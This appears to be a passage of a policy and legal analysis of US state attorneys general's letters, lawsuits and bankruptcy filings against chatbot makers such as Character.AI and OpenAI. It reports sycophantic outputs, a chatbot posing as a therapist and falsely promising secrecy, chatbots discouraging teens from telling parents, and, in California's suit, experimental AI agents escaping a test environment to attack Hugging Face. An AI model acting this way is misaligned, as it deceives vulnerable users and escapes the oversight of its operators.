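It is impossible to know how much harm faster action would have prevented, but Instagram for children offers a hint. Facebook paused it within about four months of the states' letter, while changing the existing Instagram took more than five years. The newspaper's revelations probably mattered at least as much as the letter. Still, a company gives up less by dropping a plan than by changing a product that millions of teenagers already use.

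### How far the comparison reaches

The most important legal difference, which Evelyn Douek pointed out, is that a chatbot company's own system produces the words a child reads. That will make it harder for the company to blame somebody else, although the questions about Section 230 and free speech remain open.

This difference also affects the remedy, because Meta can train a chatbot not to flirt with teenagers but can't stop teenagers from comparing themselves with their friends. Such training is imperfect, as the newspaper tests of Meta's chatbots showed, but outsiders can repeat the tests to see whether the chatbot has improved. Ordinary conversations are harder to check because they are private, and parents and researchers may not see them unless the company or the child shares them.

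Companion chatbots resemble social media most closely. Their makers, like social media companies, can benefit when a user keeps coming back, and a character that is always available and affectionate gives a lonely teenager a reason to return. A general assistant that helps with homework fits the comparison less well, although people also confide in assistants. Time limits might help a teenager who cannot stop talking to a companion, but they would not prevent harm from a single dangerous answer.

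Meta's point about teenagers switching apps may apply even more strongly to chatbots. Someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends there, but a teenager can replace one chatbot with another without persuading anybody else to move. A teenager attached to a particular character may not want a substitute, but strict rules at one company could send other teenagers to a less careful company.

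The signatories give no evidence that AI's potential harms "dwarf" those of social media, and the few incidents in the letter cannot show how the harms compare. The claim may still prove true, since chatbots can hold personal conversations with huge numbers of people and AI has many uses beyond chat.

The case for acting sooner does not depend on that forecast. Nobody needs a long-term study to decide that a chatbot should not have sexual conversations with a child, and an attorney general can demand a company's test results while the wider effects are still uncertain. Broader limits, such as keeping all teenagers away from companion chatbots, need more evidence because some teenagers may benefit from using the chatbots.

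## What the states did about AI companies afterwards

The first state lawsuit devoted to harm from a companion chatbot came less than five months after the August letter. By early December 2026, at least 12 states had sued Character Technologies or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The attorneys general had also written more letters by then, one of them much more precise than the August letter.

### Later letters

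On 5 September 2025, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a California teenager and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both of which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. They told the company that its safeguards had not worked. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI is a Delaware company based in California and wanted both offices to accept its plan to restructure. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the changes under way (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025), but he sued the company fourteen months later.

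In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies that had received the August letter. Their letter concerned "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and the danger they pose to children and vulnerable people. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, for example by praising a reckless plan. Delusional outputs are false or misleading replies, including those that reinforce a user's delusions.

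The attorneys general now named specific safeguards and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. They wanted companies to test models for these outputs before release, warn users about them and notify anyone who had received a harmful one. They also wanted outside researchers to be free to examine models before release and publish the results without the companies' approval.

It is fairly easy to tell whether a company has done most of these things, unlike "Don't hurt kids". Sycophancy is harder to define, because people often want encouragement from a chatbot and there is no agreed point at which it becomes dangerous. The letter was still only a request, and it is unclear how many companies agreed to it.

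xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026 another bipartisan group of attorneys general demanded that xAI prevent Grok from making such images and child sexual abuse material, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Kentucky sues Character.AI

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, although Utah had included Snapchat's chatbot in a broader suit against Snap in June 2025.

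Coleman alleged that the app "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). He sued under Kentucky's consumer protection and data protection laws. He also alleged that the company collected information from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. According to his complaint, as summarized in Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026), the company then used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

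Coleman asked for an order against further deceptive or unfair practices and for penalties of at least $2,000 per violation. According to LegalReader, the company replied that it was reviewing the allegations and had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for under-18s in the United States. That change helps the company's position on what children face now, but it does not address claims about what happened earlier or about the data the company had already collected.

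Other lawyers expected more cases. Joanna Forster of the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted "a kind of crescendo effect" in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

### Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 James Uthmeier of Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, in the first state lawsuit against the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Uthmeier mainly accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it could lead them to self-harm and addiction. He says Altman personally chose which features to release and pushed out the model GPT-4o without enough safety review.

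Uthmeier separately alleges that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in violation of the federal law on children's online privacy. He says tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are under 13. But he cites the federal law only as evidence that the practice is unfair under Florida law, and he states explicitly that he is not bringing a federal claim. This probably makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to a federal court.

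Uthmeier wants permanent injunctions against the data collection and the misleading marketing, damages, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. In Florida a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is easier to prove than the August letter's "knowingly".

Parts of the complaint are weak. Uthmeier blames ChatGPT for mass shootings, suicides, public humiliation and lost critical thinking, and he would have to prove causation separately for each. He also argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design, but one of his suggestions, a chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", only repeats the accusation. His other suggestion, that OpenAI should have followed its own scientists' advice on safety testing, is specific enough for a court to assess.

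On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI before any trial. He argued that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026). Judges normally grant such an order only if the state is likely to win and the harm is too urgent to wait for a trial. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request. Uthmeier had also widened an earlier investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

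### Ten more states

Eight states separately sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleged that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or the authorities (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states wanted strong safeguards (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026).

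OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. It said ChatGPT is for users aged 13 and over, that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission, and that its model for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. OpenAI also offers break reminders and parental controls.

In its defence, the company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures measure typical use, so they are weak evidence about any teenagers who talk to it for hours.

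Dan Rayfield of Oregon followed on 17 November with a 53-page complaint accusing OpenAI of violating the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children. He asked for stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion, which OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes as damages. Rayfield said that no particular incident in Oregon had led him to sue. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

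Rayfield's most useful allegations are about how the product works. His office says OpenAI often fails to confirm a parent's permission and users can easily get around the protections in its newer "ChatGPT for Teens". It also says this version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said it would contact parents if its reviewers saw signs of acute distress. A court can test whether the alerts work much more easily than it can measure how far ChatGPT has damaged the critical thinking of a whole state.

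California's suit, filed the day before Oregon's, concerns a security incident rather than child safety. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance because experimental AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the attorneys general may struggle to learn what AI companies know even with subpoenas, their strongest investigative tool.

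The October and November cases are too recent for any court to have decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

### The consumer protection argument

A deception claim in a consumer protection case concerns what the company said. Uthmeier, for example, points to OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and says parents and teenagers relied on such assurances. This approach avoids some of the hardest legal questions, because the state is challenging the company's own advertising and does not have to show that a chatbot's words fall outside free speech protection or Section 230.

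Unfairness concerns what the product does. Under the test Florida cites, the injury must be substantial, consumers must not have been reasonably able to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. OpenAI can argue that many teenagers use ChatGPT to learn and that parents could have switched on its controls. Oregon's claim about missing alerts matters to the second argument because parents cannot avoid a harm by using a control that doesn't work.

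OpenAI has already used another defence against the parents of Adam Raine, the California teenager whose death prompted the September 2025 letter. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Such evidence is more useful for disputing that ChatGPT caused a particular death than for answering a claim that OpenAI misled parents in general. A chatbot that recommends a helpline may also still say something dangerous later in the same conversation.

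OpenAI might also argue that "safe by default" is too vague to be a factual promise, and the word "helps" makes its claim somewhat easier to defend. The states have a stronger case where the company described a specific feature that did not work as promised.

The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also called for rules that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta had made a similar argument, but a state can enforce the law against one company without suing every other company in the industry.

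### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court two days later. The company wanted to sell its business, and it held users' private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The attorneys general also worried about the company's voluntary limits on minors. The Illinois Attorney General explained that they considered these limits incomplete and feared a buyer could reverse them.

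Their notice quoted a chatbot that had posed as a therapist in a test by two consumer groups. According to Jones, the chatbot had told the tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

The notice set nine conditions for a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them. The states objected again on 20 November, this time to a $10 million opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed a week earlier. The sale would affect more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*. The judge let the bid open the auction on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors,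 a New York investment firm, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, while Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults would keep their accounts and chat histories. The judge still had to approve both deals, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

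Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale would meet one of the states' main concerns, though only for users the company knows to be minors. It would not remove what the models had already learned from children's chats, so the states also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited past cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with data from children under 13. Deleting Character.AI's models would leave much less to sell, so a bankruptcy court would find this request harder to grant.

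### The suing states and the signatories

| State | Date of suit | Defendant | Attorney general's party | Signed the August letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 8 January 2026 | Character Technologies | Republican | Yes |
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Republican | Yes |
| Arizona | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | Democratic | Yes |
| Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | Republican | Yes |
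| Kansas, Montana | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | Republican | No |
| California | 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Democratic | Yes |
| Oregon | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | Democratic | No |

Nine of the 42 states that signed the August letter have sued, compared with three of the eight that did not sign. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that signing made a state more likely to sue. None of the letter's four co-sponsors is among the 12 states that have sued. Republicans hold nine of the 12 attorney general offices, a larger share than among the signatories.

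The bankruptcy coalition overlaps more with the letter's signatories. Of its 40 members, 35 had signed, including all four co-sponsors. But their concern about Character.AI predated the letter. Illinois and several other states began investigating the company after the 2024 lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, and Texas, which never signed the letter, announced an investigation that December.

The December 2025 letter is the most likely direct result of the August one, because a similar coalition wrote to the same companies. The lawsuits have more obvious causes. Rayfield attributed his lawsuit to incidents around the country, and Bonta's is about a cyberattack that happened almost a year after the August letter.

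### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the ten-year suspension of state AI laws that Skrmetti had attacked. Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, then negotiated a five-year version with an exemption for children's online safety. The exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies an argument against almost any strict rule. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

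Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, citing risks to children in particular, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the provision.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare "child safety protections". He did not define the phrase, and the exemption did not apply to the task force. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the states could keep enforcing theirs unless Congress or a court stopped them.

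The suits against OpenAI rest mostly on laws that apply to every business, so a federal ban on state AI laws may not block them. Much would depend on the ban's wording. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies design AI models, OpenAI could argue that the ban also covers an injunction to redesign ChatGPT. An exemption for child safety might then allow Oregon's case to continue, but it would not cover California's case or the October claims about adults.
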